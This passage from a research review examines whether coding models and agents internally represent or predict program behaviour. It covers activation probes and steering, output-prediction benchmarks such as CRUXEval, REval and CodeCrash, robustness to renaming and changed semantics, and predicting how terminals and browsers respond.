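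The probes for passing the tests transfer much better. When trained on one benchmark and tested on the other, they reach 0.65 to 0.67 for Laguna and 0.77 to 0.78 for Qwen, a loss of 0.05 to 0.09. Silva and colleagues take this as further evidence of an internal representation of the program. But in the experiments on single functions, predictors transferred largely by detecting hard problems, and these probes may be doing the same.

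### What it means to look 25 steps ahead

Silva and colleagues also claim that the activations contain information about programs the agent has not written yet. To test this, they paired each vector with the label that applied *k* steps later and trained a separate probe for each *k* from 0 to 50. They call the number of steps over which these predictions succeed the "latent programming horizon".

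As an example, take an agent that edits its code at steps 10, 22 and 40, with only the last edit making the tests pass. A probe at step 15 would have to give these answers:

| Steps ahead (*k*) | Step in question | Latest edit by then | Does the program pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | Step 10 | No |
| 5 | 20 | Step 10 | No |
| 10 | 25 | Step 22 | No |
| 25 | 40 | Step 40 | Yes |

At *k* = 5, the "future" program is the current one, because the agent makes no edit in between. At *k* = 10, the program is new but the answer is the same. A correct answer requires more than the present state only at *k* = 25. Real runs contain few edits, so a probe that detects only the current label should often be right about the future one. In the Karel experiment, a baseline that assumed no change beat every probe at predicting one step ahead, but Silva and colleagues do not report such a baseline.

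For Laguna, the AUC for passing the tests starts at about 0.77 on Verified and 0.82 on Pro. It falls to roughly 0.55 and 0.65 at 25 steps, then levels off at about 0.52 and 0.60 through 50 steps. The curves for Qwen have a similar shape. The decline therefore ends at the 25-step horizon, but prediction remains slightly better than chance beyond it.

The researchers left out the last 50 steps of each run so that they could compare every value of *k* on the same data. The harness stopped every run at 100 steps, so this left only the first half of the longer runs. A second version of the analysis, with *k* up to 15, kept nearly all the runs and gave the same general shape.

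### What else the probes could be reading

The probes pass the shuffled-label check described earlier, and the split by task shows they have not memorised the outcomes of particular tasks. Neither check shows what the probes are detecting, and at least three things other than a model of the program could produce the signal.

The most obvious one is whether the agent has edited anything yet. Silva and colleagues also label the text before the first edit, using the original program. That program fails the tests, since the agent's task is to fix it, and it can't have fewer failing tests than at the start or any new failures. All text before the first edit therefore has a negative label for three of the four properties.

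A probe could score well by detecting only whether the agent has made an edit. Suppose half of the recorded positions come before the first edit, when the program still fails, and half of the later ones belong to a program that passes. Such a probe would then have an AUC of 0.83. These proportions are made up, and the match with the study's best score for passing the tests is a coincidence. The real proportions vary from run to run, and the study includes no baseline that would show how much of the signal comes from detecting edits.

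The second possibility is that the probe detects test output. Agents run tests as they work, and the results stay in the transcript. After a line such as `3 failed, 41 passed`, a probe can do well by picking up a trace of that line in the activations. The benchmark's tests may differ from the ones the agent ran, but their results will often agree. The activations would then contain information about the program, but only because the agent had just read it. This would not meet Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's condition that no equally simple function could compute the property directly from the input.

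The third is task difficulty. Di Cicco's probe reached 0.88 from the prompt alone, and Silva and colleagues cite 2025 work that predicts a model's accuracy from the question, before the model answers. An agent that has read an easy bug report will probably have working code 50 steps later, regardless of what it is doing now.

Task difficulty can't fully explain the look-ahead curves, because it doesn't change during a run and the curves fall steeply. But a combination of difficulty, whether the agent has made an edit, and what its last test run printed would produce roughly the right shape. The curves would fall because edits and test output are more informative about the current program than about later versions, and they would level off because difficulty remains informative throughout.

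Each task was attempted ten times, so one can make a much sharper comparison between attempts at the same task. To test for a representation of the current program, one could choose pairs of attempts at the same step, where both agents have edited the code and neither has run a test since, and where one program passes and the other fails. A probe that ranks the passing program higher in more than half of these pairs must be using something other than the task's difficulty. To test for planning, one could choose pairs in which both programs currently fail but one agent will have a working program *k* steps later.

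Even success on that second test would not show whether the plan is represented separately from the agent's text. Agents often write out what they intend to do, so a probe could pick up a good diagnosis from the agent's own words. Comparing the probe with a classifier that reads only the transcript would show how much the activations add. This comparison matters because Silva and colleagues define a latent program representation as independent of the text the agent has written or will write.

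They say their probes show that the information can be decoded from the agent's activations, but do not establish that the agent uses it. They leave it to future work to steer along a probe's direction and measure the effect on the agent's next edit. They expect frontier models to have similar representations, but say this has yet to be demonstrated.

### Steering an agent while it works

The nearest thing to a causal test is *TACT* (Sui, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which studies two bad habits that agents develop in long runs rather than whether their code works. An agent "overthinks" when it keeps reasoning about information it already has, and "overacts" when it issues one command after another without taking in the results. The researchers labelled steps as overthinking, overacting or neither, and found two directions in the activations that separate the bad steps from the good ones with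 an AUC of about 0.9.

During a run, the method measures how far each step's activations lie along the two directions and shifts them back if they have moved too far. Across three benchmarks, this raised the share of tasks solved by an average of 5.8 percentage points for Qwen3.5-27B and 4.8 for Gemma-4-26B-A4B. It also reduced the steps needed to solve a task by up to 26%.

A second group has since reproduced the gain, though on the same Qwen model and not a larger one. In *Optimistic Online Learning for Coding Agents with Aggregate Feedback*, Luan, Qiu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the method from its description because the original code was not yet public. They tested two versions, "Cap" and "Gate". Cap reduces any value beyond a limit to the limit itself, so if the limit is 2 standard deviations, a value of 3 becomes 2. Gate moves the value towards the limit, and a strength setting determines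 whether it stops short or goes past. At a strength of 0.5, the 3 becomes 2.5.

| Method | SWE-bench Verified (% solved) | Terminal-Bench 2.0 (% solved) |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 55.0 | 28.1 |
| Gate, fixed strength | 57.0 | 30.3 |
| Cap, fixed limit | 62.0 | 32.6 |
| Gate, strength chosen at each step | 63.0 | 32.6 |
| Cap, limit chosen at each step | 65.0 | 34.8 |

Terminal-Bench 2.0 has only 89 tasks, so the improvement from 28.1% to 32.6% amounts to four more solved. The last two rows show results for Luan and colleagues' own algorithm, which picks the setting at every step. It uses the activations to predict which setting will keep the agent within the normal range, and corrects its predictions using each task's outcome. A trial of five strengths of Gate on four tasks motivated this approach. The agent could solve three of the tasks with at least one strength, but no single strength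 worked for all three.

These results show that changing an agent's activations while it works can change how many tasks it solves, which the correctness probes have not shown. They don't establish that these two directions matter in particular, because Luan and colleagues did not compare them with random directions, and limiting extreme activations might help for other reasons. An agent could also stop repeating the same steps without knowing any more about the program.

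A comparable test for correctness would use an agent whose code is broken and strengthen the direction in its activations that Silva and colleagues' probes associate with passing the tests. If the agent relies on that direction, it should run fewer tests and submit sooner. Weakening the direction in an agent whose code already works should make it keep checking.

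## How well do models predict what a program will do when it runs?

Anyone can show a model a program and ask what it will print, so such tests cover closed frontier models as well as open-weight ones. They don't reveal how a model reaches its answer, though carefully chosen questions can rule out some explanations.

### Predicting the output of a short function

Gu, Rozière and colleagues (2024), in *CRUXEval*, built the standard test from 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines. One of them, slightly simplified, is:

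```
def f(string):
    string = string.rstrip("a")
    string = string.rstrip("e")
    return string
```

The model has to predict what `f("xxxxaaee")` returns. The first step, `rstrip("a")`, removes every "a" from the end of a string, but this one ends in "e", so nothing changes. The second step removes the two e's, and the function returns `"xxxxaa"`. GPT-4 answered `"xxxx"`. A reader who noticed that the function strips a's and e's, but did not follow the order of the two steps, would make the same mistake.

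Code Llama, an open-weight model, wrote the functions. Gu and colleagues kept the ones they thought a good programmer could work out in about a minute without notes. In a second version of the task, the model being tested gets the output and has to find an input that produces it.

Predicting a program's output was hard for models in early 2024. GPT-4 correctly predicted what a function would return 63% of the time when it answered immediately and 81% when it first wrote out its steps. The best open-weight models scored 44% without writing out steps. Some open-weight models that developers had fine-tuned on text from GPT models beat Code Llama by over 20 points at writing functions, but were not significantly better at predicting what functions return.

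The best models have since come close to a perfect score on the test. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (Spiess, Devanbu and Barr, 2026) reports 99% for two closed models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. CWM, an open-weight model that Meta trained on execution traces, scores 85.0% according to *Debugging code world models* (2026). Strings make up 46% of the correct outputs but 73% of CWM's wrong predictions, perhaps because a model receives text as tokens that often span several characters.

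The open-weight models used in interpretability research are much weaker. Chen and colleagues, who traced how answers form layer by layer, also tested older models with about 7 billion parameters on 200 of the CRUXEval functions. DeepSeek-Coder predicted 45.5% of the outputs correctly, CodeLlama 36.5% and Llama 2 17.5%. Probe findings from such models may generalize poorly to a model that scores 99%.

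A coding agent doesn't need to predict these outputs because it can run the function. In a pilot study for *Codoku* (2026), an agent built on the open-weight model GLM 5.2 solved all 1,600 CRUXEval tasks, each within five minutes. The benchmark is therefore informative only about models without tools, and the rest of this section concerns such models unless otherwise noted.

### Right outputs from the wrong path

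A model can give the right output without having followed the program. *Reasoning Runtime Behavior of a Program with LLM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces REval, a benchmark that tests for this with four questions about the same program and input: whether a certain line runs, what value and type a variable has after that line, which line runs next, and what the final output is. Someone who works through the program needs the earlier answers to get the later ones.

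GPT-4-Turbo, the best of the 15 models tested, correctly answered 88% of the questions about whether a line runs, 71% about variables and 83% about the output, but 58% about which line runs next. Across all the models, average accuracy was 62% for outputs and only 19% for the next line. The models therefore probably produced many correct outputs without stepping through the code. Some of the programs came from HumanEval, a popular set of exercises, so some models may have seen similar examples in training.

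Each model also received a consistency score from 0 to 100. A model gets full marks for a problem if all four answers are right, half if only the first three are, a quarter if only the first two are, and an eighth if only the first is. It gets nothing if it misses a question and then gets a later one right. GPT-4-Turbo scored 42.5, and the average was 10.3.

*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) repeats the idea with recent models and much longer runs. It contains 400 cases drawn from 371 Python and C++ programs, mostly solutions to programming contests. The core of one looks like this, in condensed form:

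```
cnt0 = cnt1 = ans = 0
for ch in S:
    if ch == '0':
        dp0, dp1 = 1, cnt0 + cnt1
    else:
        dp0, dp1 = cnt1, cnt0 + 1
    ans += dp1
    cnt0, cnt1 = dp0, dp1
print(ans)
```

If `S` is `00110`, the loop runs five times and the program prints 9. If `S` is `01` repeated 501 times, the loop runs 1,002 times and the program prints 251502. Two more questions use the long input, but the program stops halfway through the loop or just after it, and the model has to give the values of `ans`, `cnt1` and `dp1` at that point.

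The researchers ran four models, three of them with reasoning both on and off. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the only closed model, "off" means its minimal setting. The scores are percentages of the questions that the models answered.

| Model | Output, short run | Output, long run | State inside loop | State after loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning on | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, reasoning on | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
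| GLM 5.3, reasoning on | 87.2 | 64.5 | 36.2 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning on | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning off | 46.2 | 32.9 | 7.8 | 12.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, reasoning off | 19.2 | 14.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning off | 12.2 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Most of the models' ability to predict what a program will do depends on reasoning, as one would expect if they keep track of the program's state by writing it down. Without reasoning, even DeepSeek V4 Pro almost never correctly predicted the state partway through a run.

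Longer runs are harder to predict on the whole. Across the Python cases, when the four reasoning models were given the long input instead of the short one, 339 answers changed from correct to wrong and 26 from wrong to correct. But the long inputs also involve larger numbers and different branches, so the number of steps may not be the cause. Within each type of question, programs with longer runs or more data were not clearly harder to predict.

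One reason may be that a model doesn't have to take every step. In the example, `ans` equals *n*(*n* + 1) after *n* repetitions of `01`, so after 501 repetitions it is 501 × 502, or 251,502. A model that spots this pattern can replace 1,002 passes through the loop with one multiplication. It would understand the program well without simulating it. The paper notes that accuracy doesn't show whether a model simulated the program, used a formula or recognized a familiar algorithm.

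The last column of the table hints at such shortcuts. In the example, the state after the loop is the number the program prints plus two others. A model that had simulated the whole run would have computed all three, yet GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.5 points lower on the state questions than on the printed outputs. Some of that gap may come from the format, because the state questions also use slightly altered source code and require structured answers.

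The benchmark's only library code, a routine from NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks, was by far the hardest. With reasoning on, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 6 of 120 questions about it, and none of the 60 about state. No other model or setting got any right. One routine can't represent all library code, but the result suggests that performance on contest solutions may not carry over to the software that agents usually work on.

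### Predicting the behaviour of real test suites

Bogomolov and Zharov tested models on such software in June 2026. They took tests from SWE-bench Verified, which covers 12 Python repositories, choosing those that failed before a bug fix and passed after it. They ran the tests on both versions of the code, recorded what happened, and reduced the data to 435 cases.

For each case, a model received up to 500,000 characters of source code, including every function the test runs, together with the test file. This is easier than an agent's usual position, because someone had already found the relevant code. The model had no tools and could not run anything. It had to reply with two to four sentences of explanation and a set of predictions:

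- whether the test passes, and if not, on which line it fails and with what type of exception
- how much memory it needs at its peak, and how long it takes
- up to 20 functions and 20 lines that take the most time, and as many again that allocate the most memory

The published scores cover everything except the failing line and the exception type. The last two columns of the table below convert the average error on a logarithmic scale into a factor. For example, GPT-5.4's memory error of 0.57 means its estimates were typically off by a factor of 10 to the power 0.57, or about 3.7. If a test needs 10 MB, an error of that size would give an estimate of 37 MB or 2.7 MB.

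| Model | Type | Failures caught (%) | F1 for failures | Memory wrong by a factor of | Time wrong by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 73.5 | 0.84 | 5.4 | 4.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open-weight | 49.5 | 0.60 | 6.2 | 8.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Closed | 39.0 | 0.55 | 5.7 | 22 |
| GPT-5 mini | Closed | 39.5 | 0.50 | 15 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Closed | 34.5 | 0.49 | 6.8 | 15 |
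| Qwen3.5-397B | Open-weight | 32.0 | 0.45 | 6.7 | 12 |
| GPT-5.2 | Closed | 27.0 | 0.39 | 4.3 | 7.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 23.5 | 0.38 | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| CWM | Open-weight | 21.0 | 0.32 | 10 | 65 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Closed | 18.5 | 0.28 | 8.1 | 42 |
| Qwen3-235B | Open-weight | 8.0 | 0.15 | 7.4 | 10 |
| Qwen3-30B | Open-weight | 2.5 | 0.05 | 5.3 | 20 |

GPT-5.5 is far better than the other models at predicting failures. When it predicted one, it was right 99% of the time. The other models missed at least half of the failures because they strongly tended to predict that tests would pass. When GPT-5.4 predicted a failure, it was right 96% of the time, but it caught fewer than a quarter of them. Bogomolov and Zharov think that models predict what code does from what its words suggest rather than from its structure.

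An F1 score ignores correctly predicted passes, so it makes the models look worse than they were. The reported percentages are all consistent with 200 of the 435 tests failing. If 200 did fail, GPT-5.5 predicted about 87% of all outcomes correctly and GPT-5.4 about 64%, while always answering "passes" would be right 54% of the time. Always answering "fails" would give an F1 of 0.63, higher than every model's score except GPT-5.5's.

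For memory and time, the models' predictions varied less than the true values. If one test uses a hundred times as much memory as another, GPT-5.4 would on average predict about 30 times as much, and CWM about twice as much. Qwen3-30B had the third-smallest memory error although its predictions barely followed the true values, so a model can do fairly well on this measure by guessing a typical value. Bogomolov and Zharov also report that most models overestimate by a factor of ten or more. They base this on the fitted line's value for a test that uses one byte or takes one millisecond, which is a poor guide to typical tests. The typical overestimate can't be tenfold, because the average error is a factor of 3.7.

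The models did worst at finding the code that took the most time to run. The most time-consuming function was among a model's first five guesses in at most 17% of cases, and the most time-consuming line in at most 11%. Most of the functions and lines they named had not run. Putting each model's guesses in the right order would have improved the ranking scores by about half for functions and doubled them for lines, so the models were bad both at choosing candidates and at ranking them. The line scores may be a little unfair because the models had to give line numbers but saw only excerpts of files, and nothing in the prompt template suggests that the lines were numbered.

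CWM was trained on execution traces, but it did worse than Qwen3-30B, a general model of similar size, on most of the measures. In 247 cases it predicted a running time of 0 milliseconds, and its output stated that the time could not be calculated precisely. It did catch more failures than Qwen3-30B, which almost always predicted a pass. Skill at tracing short functions evidently doesn't carry over to predicting memory use, running time or the behavior of code spread across a library.

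A footnote in the paper describes the same weakness in an agent. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which supervised the experiments, kept predicting that a run would take around 20 minutes, whether it took 7 minutes or 2 hours. Although an agent can run a function to see its output, it has to wait for a job to finish to find out how long it takes.

These results may already understate what models can do. GPT-5.5 more than doubled the F1 of GPT-5.4, its immediate predecessor in the table. A model's score can also depend heavily on its reasoning setting. On the contest programs, which provide the nearest evidence on later models, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 74.8% overall with reasoning and 25.2% at the minimal setting. That benchmark doesn't cover memory, time or test outcomes.

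### Changing the names

If models rely on what the words in a program suggest, changing those words without changing what the program does should lower their scores. *When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) tested this by replacing the names of classes, functions and variables in four ways. The test used 37 samples from ClassEval, whose classes have descriptive names, and 96 contest solutions from LiveCodeBench, where many names are one or two letters long. The models were GPT-4o and three open-weight models, none of them a reasoning model. The scores are percentages, averaged over the four models.

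| Names | Example | ClassEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | | 85 | 90 |
| Placeholders | `var1`, `method1` | 81 | 83 |
| Medical terms | `adrenaline_fd` | 83 | 81 |
| Misleading | `compute_max` for a sum | 81 | 87 |
| Nearly identical | strings of l's and 1's | 76 | 76 |

The model did worst when variable names were hard to tell apart, such as `llll1l` and `lll1ll`, which a human reader would also mix up. If it simply relied on what the names suggest, it should have done worst when they were misleading. Much of the drop in performance may therefore come from confusing one variable with another, which is a failure of state tracking.

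Names in a program can also prompt a model to recall a memorized output. Le and colleagues changed the inputs so that each program had a new correct output, then counted how often a model gave the old one. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o gave the old output 13 times with the original names, 5 times with nearly identical names and 2 times with misleading names. For the open-weight Llama 4 Maverick, the counts were 9, 5 and 3. The effect is small, but it shows that some correct answers on public benchmarks come from recall.

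Renaming hurts performance far more when a model has to say what code is for. GPT-4o recognised a class as a game of Minesweeper, but once the names were changed, it only described the code line by line. Its average score for summarising classes fell from 87 to 59. This loss is reasonable because names carry information about a program's purpose, even though they don't affect its output.

### Comments that lie

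*CodeCrash* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied several kinds of change to the same 1,279 questions from CRUXEval and LiveCodeBench. Some changed only the code's structure, by replacing names with neutral ones, making conditions more complicated without changing their meaning, or adding code that never runs. Others added false text as comments, as messages for the program to print, or as plausible but wrong hints about the result. In the `rstrip` example, a false hint might be that the function removes all trailing a's and e's.

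Seventeen open-weight and closed models without built-in reasoning answered immediately. Rewriting the conditions lowered their average score by less than 2 percentage points, renaming lowered it by about 5, and adding dead code lowered it by about 6. All three changes together lowered it by 14. False comments and false messages each lowered it by about 13 points, and false hints by about 11. The models could handle complicated conditions but had trouble ignoring English text that contradicted the code.

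Telling the models to ignore comments made almost no difference when they answered immediately. Writing out the steps first helped more, reducing the average relative loss from 24% to 15% for false comments and from 20% to 6% for false hints. Printed messages remained a problem because the models often worked them into their reasoning.

Reasoning models mostly kept their accuracy when the code was changed, with one exception. The open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B lost at most 5 points under any of the changes tested on them. OpenAI's o3-mini, a closed model, lost little from structural changes and printed messages, but false hints lowered its LiveCodeBench score by 20 points at low reasoning effort and by 28 at high effort, because more reasoning made it more likely to accept the hint.

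QwQ-32B usually rejected the hints, but on four of the 479 LiveCodeBench problems it wrote more than 32,000 tokens. In one case that Lam and colleagues examined, it worked out the correct answer early, found that the hint differed, and rechecked its work repeatedly. It never settled on an answer and ended by repeating "Hmm" over 12,000 times.

### Equivalent programs and new inputs

Spiess and colleagues ran similar tests on newer models. They swapped operands, exchanged the two branches of `if` statements while reversing the condition, turned `for` loops into `while` loops and inserted dead code. In a separate test, they gave variables common but irrelevant names from real projects. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on CRUXEval fell from 99% to 96% on the rewritten code and 98% on the renamed code. The smaller GPT-5 Nano fell from 97% to 88% on the rewritten code and 94% on the renamed code. GPT-5.2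 fell to 76% in both tests.

GPT-5.2's accuracy also fell to 76% when Spiess and colleagues left the functions and inputs alone and only added instructions about types and exceptions to the prompt. Renaming and rewriting therefore don't seem to have a special effect on it, which complicates reading its drop as evidence of a model that depends on appearances. The 99% seems to be the unusual result, tied to the exact original text. GPT-5.2 may have recognised the benchmark, or something about that run may have been different.

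The researchers also ran each of 684 functions on ten new inputs and counted how many functions each model predicted correctly on all ten. Gemini 3 Pro did so for 97% of the functions, GPT-5 Nano for 83% and GPT-5.2 for 56%. The researchers take GPT-5.2's result as a sign of weak understanding. But GPT-5.2 predicted about 80% of the individual outputs correctly, and if its mistakes were spread randomly, it would have gotten all ten right for only about 10% of the functions. It apparently understood many functions reliably but others hardly at all.

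Some of the new inputs made a function crash. With the original prompt, GPT-5.2 predicted the right exception in 15% of these cases and Gemini 3 Pro in 49%. Adding an instruction to consider exceptions and one example raised these figures to 81% and 98%. The models could work out that the code would crash, but by default they predicted a normal-looking value. The same tendency may explain part of the bias towards predicting that tests will pass in Bogomolov and Zharov's results, although their prompt offered failure and error as possible answers.

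The problem also affects models with tools. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) finds that coding agents are sensitive to how the surrounding code is written, even when its behaviour stays the same. Running the models in a different harness can change their robustness ranking.

### Changing the rules of the language

All of the changes so far keep Python's rules the same, so a model can rely on what it has learned about the language. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, changed what the symbols mean. They defined a small version of C with formal rules and included the rules in the prompt. In one variant, familiar operators swap meanings, so `x = 7 + 2` sets `x` to 5, and a loop that begins `while (x < 3)` continues as long as `x` is greater than 3. In another, symbols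 from an ancient Caucasian script replace the operators and keywords.

A system that follows the supplied rules should do equally well on all three versions. The scores below show how often, in per cent, reasoning models correctly predicted the final values of the variables in 162 short programs that people had adapted from coding exercises.

| Model | Type | Usual meanings | Swapped meanings | Unfamiliar symbols |
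|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 32B | Open-weight | 95 | 3 | 77 |
| QwQ-32B | Open-weight | 98 | 7 | 86 |
| o3-mini | Closed | 100 | 63 | 95 |
| GPT-5 mini | Closed | 100 | 79 | 99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 99 | 98 | 100 |

The two open-weight models did well at applying rules they had just read when the symbols were unfamiliar, but failed when a rule contradicted the usual meaning of a familiar symbol. Models without built-in reasoning also failed with swapped meanings, even when they wrote out their steps, and none got more than 4% right in this test. The notation also matters, since QwQ-32B scored 71% instead of 7% when the same rules were written in a second, coarser notation.

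Gemini 2.5 Pro can overcome the habit of assuming the usual meanings, at least in short programs. But on much more complicated, randomly generated programs with a median length of almost 800 lines, it scored 69% with the usual meanings and 39% with swapped ones. GPT-5 mini's score fell from 55% to 17%. An interpreter's accuracy wouldn't depend on how unfamiliar a program looks, but these models seem to have more trouble with unfamiliar meanings when the program is also complicated.

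Thimmaiah and colleagues also asked models for the full execution trace, with every rule in the order it applies. A trace counted as correct only if every step was right. The best result was 35%, from Gemini 2.5 Pro on the short programs, and most models never produced a correct trace. Yet Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted the final values almost perfectly. REval found the same mismatch between answers and steps in older models.

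### Telling an interpreter from a good guesser

A faithful interpreter has to give the same output when a change to the code doesn't affect the program's behaviour, and the correct new output when even a small change does. Renaming and rewriting test only the first requirement. A model that recognised a famous function and ignored every detail of the code would pass these tests easily, because the right answer never changes. It would fail if replacing `<` with `<=` changed the output.

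*The Path Not Taken* (2026) uses a benchmark, DexBench, that pairs predicting which lines of a program run with finding a change to the input that sends the program down a different path. For the second task, a model has to know which condition decides the path and how the input affects that condition, so it can't just recall a familiar output. In the paper's tests, GPT-5 Mini and Grok-4 Reasoning, both closed models, were sensitive to which alternative path they had to reach.

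The kind of mistakes a model makes also helps distinguish simulation from guessing. A model that simulates a program imperfectly should make more errors on longer runs, and once it gets a variable wrong, it should also get later values that depend on that variable wrong. The errors of a model that guesses should depend more on how unusual the program looks. Spiess and colleagues found that accuracy across their 14 models fell from 59% for runs with at most one decision, such as a loop or `if` condition, to 34% for runs with more than 27. Gemini 3 Pro did not show this decline.

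Human programmers don't meet the strict standard either. A function called `compute_max` that returns a sum would mislead many of them, and most would make mistakes if `+` suddenly meant minus. They also skip steps when they see a pattern, as in the loop with 1,002 passes. Relying on names is sensible when they are usually accurate. It becomes a weakness in debugging, where the programmer is looking for the place where the code's behavior doesn't match its names and comments.

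## How well do models predict how a terminal, browser or desktop will respond?

To predict what a function returns, a model needs only the code and the input. A terminal's response also depends on the machine's files, installed packages and running processes, most of which never appear in the transcript. Researchers test this kind of prediction by giving a model a description of the environment *c*, the observations *o* and actions *a* so far, and the next action. The model has to write the observation that the real system would return:

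*ôₜ₊₁* = *f*(*c*, *o₀* … *oₜ*, *a₀* … *aₜ*).

*From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that runs `pip install pandas`. The terminal reports that `pip` installed pandas 3.0.0, python-dateutil and six. To predict this output, a model has to identify pandas's dependencies, use an earlier screen to determine that one of them, numpy, is already installed, and give the current version numbers. With prompting alone, a model predicted that `pip` would install only pandas, and in the wrong version.

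On a desktop, the model might have to describe the print view that opens after a click on File and then Print in a spreadsheet program, including its settings and a preview of the document. It can infer the layout from similar programs and the preview from the spreadsheet, but the list of printers depends on the machine.

### A benchmark built from real sessions

The Qwen Team, which develops the open-weight Qwen models, published AgentWorldBench in June 2026 as part of *Qwen-AgentWorld*. The team ran five frontier agents on tasks from nine existing benchmarks, recorded the real response to every action, and selected 2,170 steps from seven domains. The model receives screens as text listing their buttons, menus and other elements, so the benchmark doesn't test how well it predicts images. For screens, the team favoured harder steps and left out trivial ones such as typing into a box.

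GPT-5.2 judges each prediction by comparing it with the real response. It rates format, factuality, consistency with earlier steps, realism and overall quality (mainly completeness). The scores below run from 0 to 100. None of the models scored was trained specifically as a simulator. The first three are closed and the last two are open-weight.

| Domain | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Kimi K2.6 | Qwen3.6-35B |
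|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to outside services | 70.1 | 69.9 | 59.1 | 65.2 | 43.0 |
| Software engineering tools | 66.3 | 64.6 | 59.1 | 58.8 | 40.7 |
| Terminal | 53.7 | 57.5 | 52.5 | 52.5 | 43.8 |
| Web search | 37.3 | 29.3 | 30.2 | 27.5 | 18.8 |
| Desktop | 68.6 | 70.2 | 66.9 | 60.8 | 55.5 |
| Android | 60.0 | 61.7 | 61.4 | 58.9 | 51.9 |
| Browser | 51.8 | 51.4 | 52.8 | 50.2 | 46.5 |
| Average | 58.3 | 57.8 | 54.6 | 53.4 | 42.9 |

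Web search is the hardest domain for every model, because the correct prediction depends on what a search engine returns on a particular day. The Qwen Team's own trained simulator averaged 58.7, barely above GPT-5.4.

Later models have not done much better. In October 2026, Long and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol on four of the domains. It scored 2 to 3 points higher than GPT-5.4 had on the terminal, Android and browser steps, and slightly lower on software engineering. The open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 60.7 on the terminal, compared with 55.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because its format score was much higher.

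Factuality is the weakest of the five dimensions. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 93 for format and 38 for factuality on browser steps, and 66 and 42 on the terminal. It can reproduce the text format of a web page but often gets the contents wrong.

### What a score of 58 means

The score is based on average ratings, not the percentage of correct predictions. The judge rates each dimension from 1 to 5, and the scores that Long and colleagues report for single predictions imply that a 1 becomes 0 and a 5 becomes 100. GPT-5.4's 58.3 is therefore an average rating of about 3.3, which a model could reach without ever predicting a response exactly. The prediction that missed two of the three packages and got the pandas version wrong scored 55.

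The judge also makes allowances for facts that no model could know. In the terminal domain, it sorts the content of a response into three types:

- Content that follows from the session, such as the text of a file the agent has just written, must match exactly.
- Content that existed before the session, such as the version of a preinstalled compiler, only has to be plausible.
- Details such as process numbers and timestamps only need the right format and a sensible range. If the real process number is 18204, then 42731 is just as good.

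Scoring is stricter in the search domain, where a prediction that contradicts the reference answer gets no credit for factuality, however reasonable it looks. The low search scores therefore partly reflect gaps in the models' knowledge of the web, and comparing scores across domains is risky.

The Qwen Team repeated the scoring with Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judges. Gemini was the most lenient and GPT-5.2 the strictest, so the absolute scores depend on the judge. The judges ranked the models similarly, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 between pairs of judges, where 1 means the same order. But the four best general models scored within about 2 points of one another, so their order could still differ between judges.

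An appendix to *Qwen-AgentWorld* reports something closer to a real accuracy figure. It uses programs to check predictions for steps whose outcome is predictable enough, with each program checking one specific point. Some check whether the model predicts an error when an action is bound to fail, such as deleting a file that doesn't exist. Others check whether the prediction is consistent with a change made earlier in the session. The table shows the percentage of checks passed.

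| Domain | Errors, GPT-5.4 | Errors, Claude Opus 4.6 | Earlier changes, GPT-5.4 | Earlier changes, Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to outside services | 85 | 78 | 88 | 80 |
| Software engineering tools | 65 | 60 | 62 | 51 |
| Terminal | 89 | 81 | 54 | 56 |
| Desktop | 72 | 59 | 55 | 52 |
| Android | 83 | 79 | 84 | 80 |
| Browser | 80 | 60 | 85 | 84 |

On the terminal, both models usually recognised that a command would fail but lost track of earlier changes in almost half of the cases. One reason may be that terminals often change state silently, whereas many online services reply with a copy of the record they have just changed. The error figures somewhat overstate the models' ability, because every action in that test failed, so a model that always predicted an error would pass every check.

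Agents also make such predictions without being prompted to. The Qwen Team studied a 35-billion-parameter agent with no simulator training and searched its reasoning for explicit predictions of what a terminal would do next. About 70% of these predictions matched the terminal's actual response in meaning. The agent chose when to predict, so it may have avoided the hard cases.

### From single steps to whole sessions

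An agent that plans several steps ahead needs a series of good predictions, because each predicted response becomes part of the history used to predict the next. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied this in five text-only environments. ALFWorld is a household where the agent finds and moves objects, SciWorld is a science laboratory, and TextWorld is a text adventure. WebShop imitates an online shop, and StableToolBench returns the output of software tools.

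A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the real response exactly, including whether the task was complete. Closed models were prompted with and without three examples, and two small open-weight models were trained on tens of thousands of recorded sessions. The first three columns below give the percentage of correct predictions.

| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B, trained | Consistency ratio, trained |
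|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 64.7 | 77.0 | 99.9 | 0.96 |
| SciWorld | 56.8 | 73.1 | 98.6 | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | 17.7 | 49.1 | 70.6 | 0.92 |
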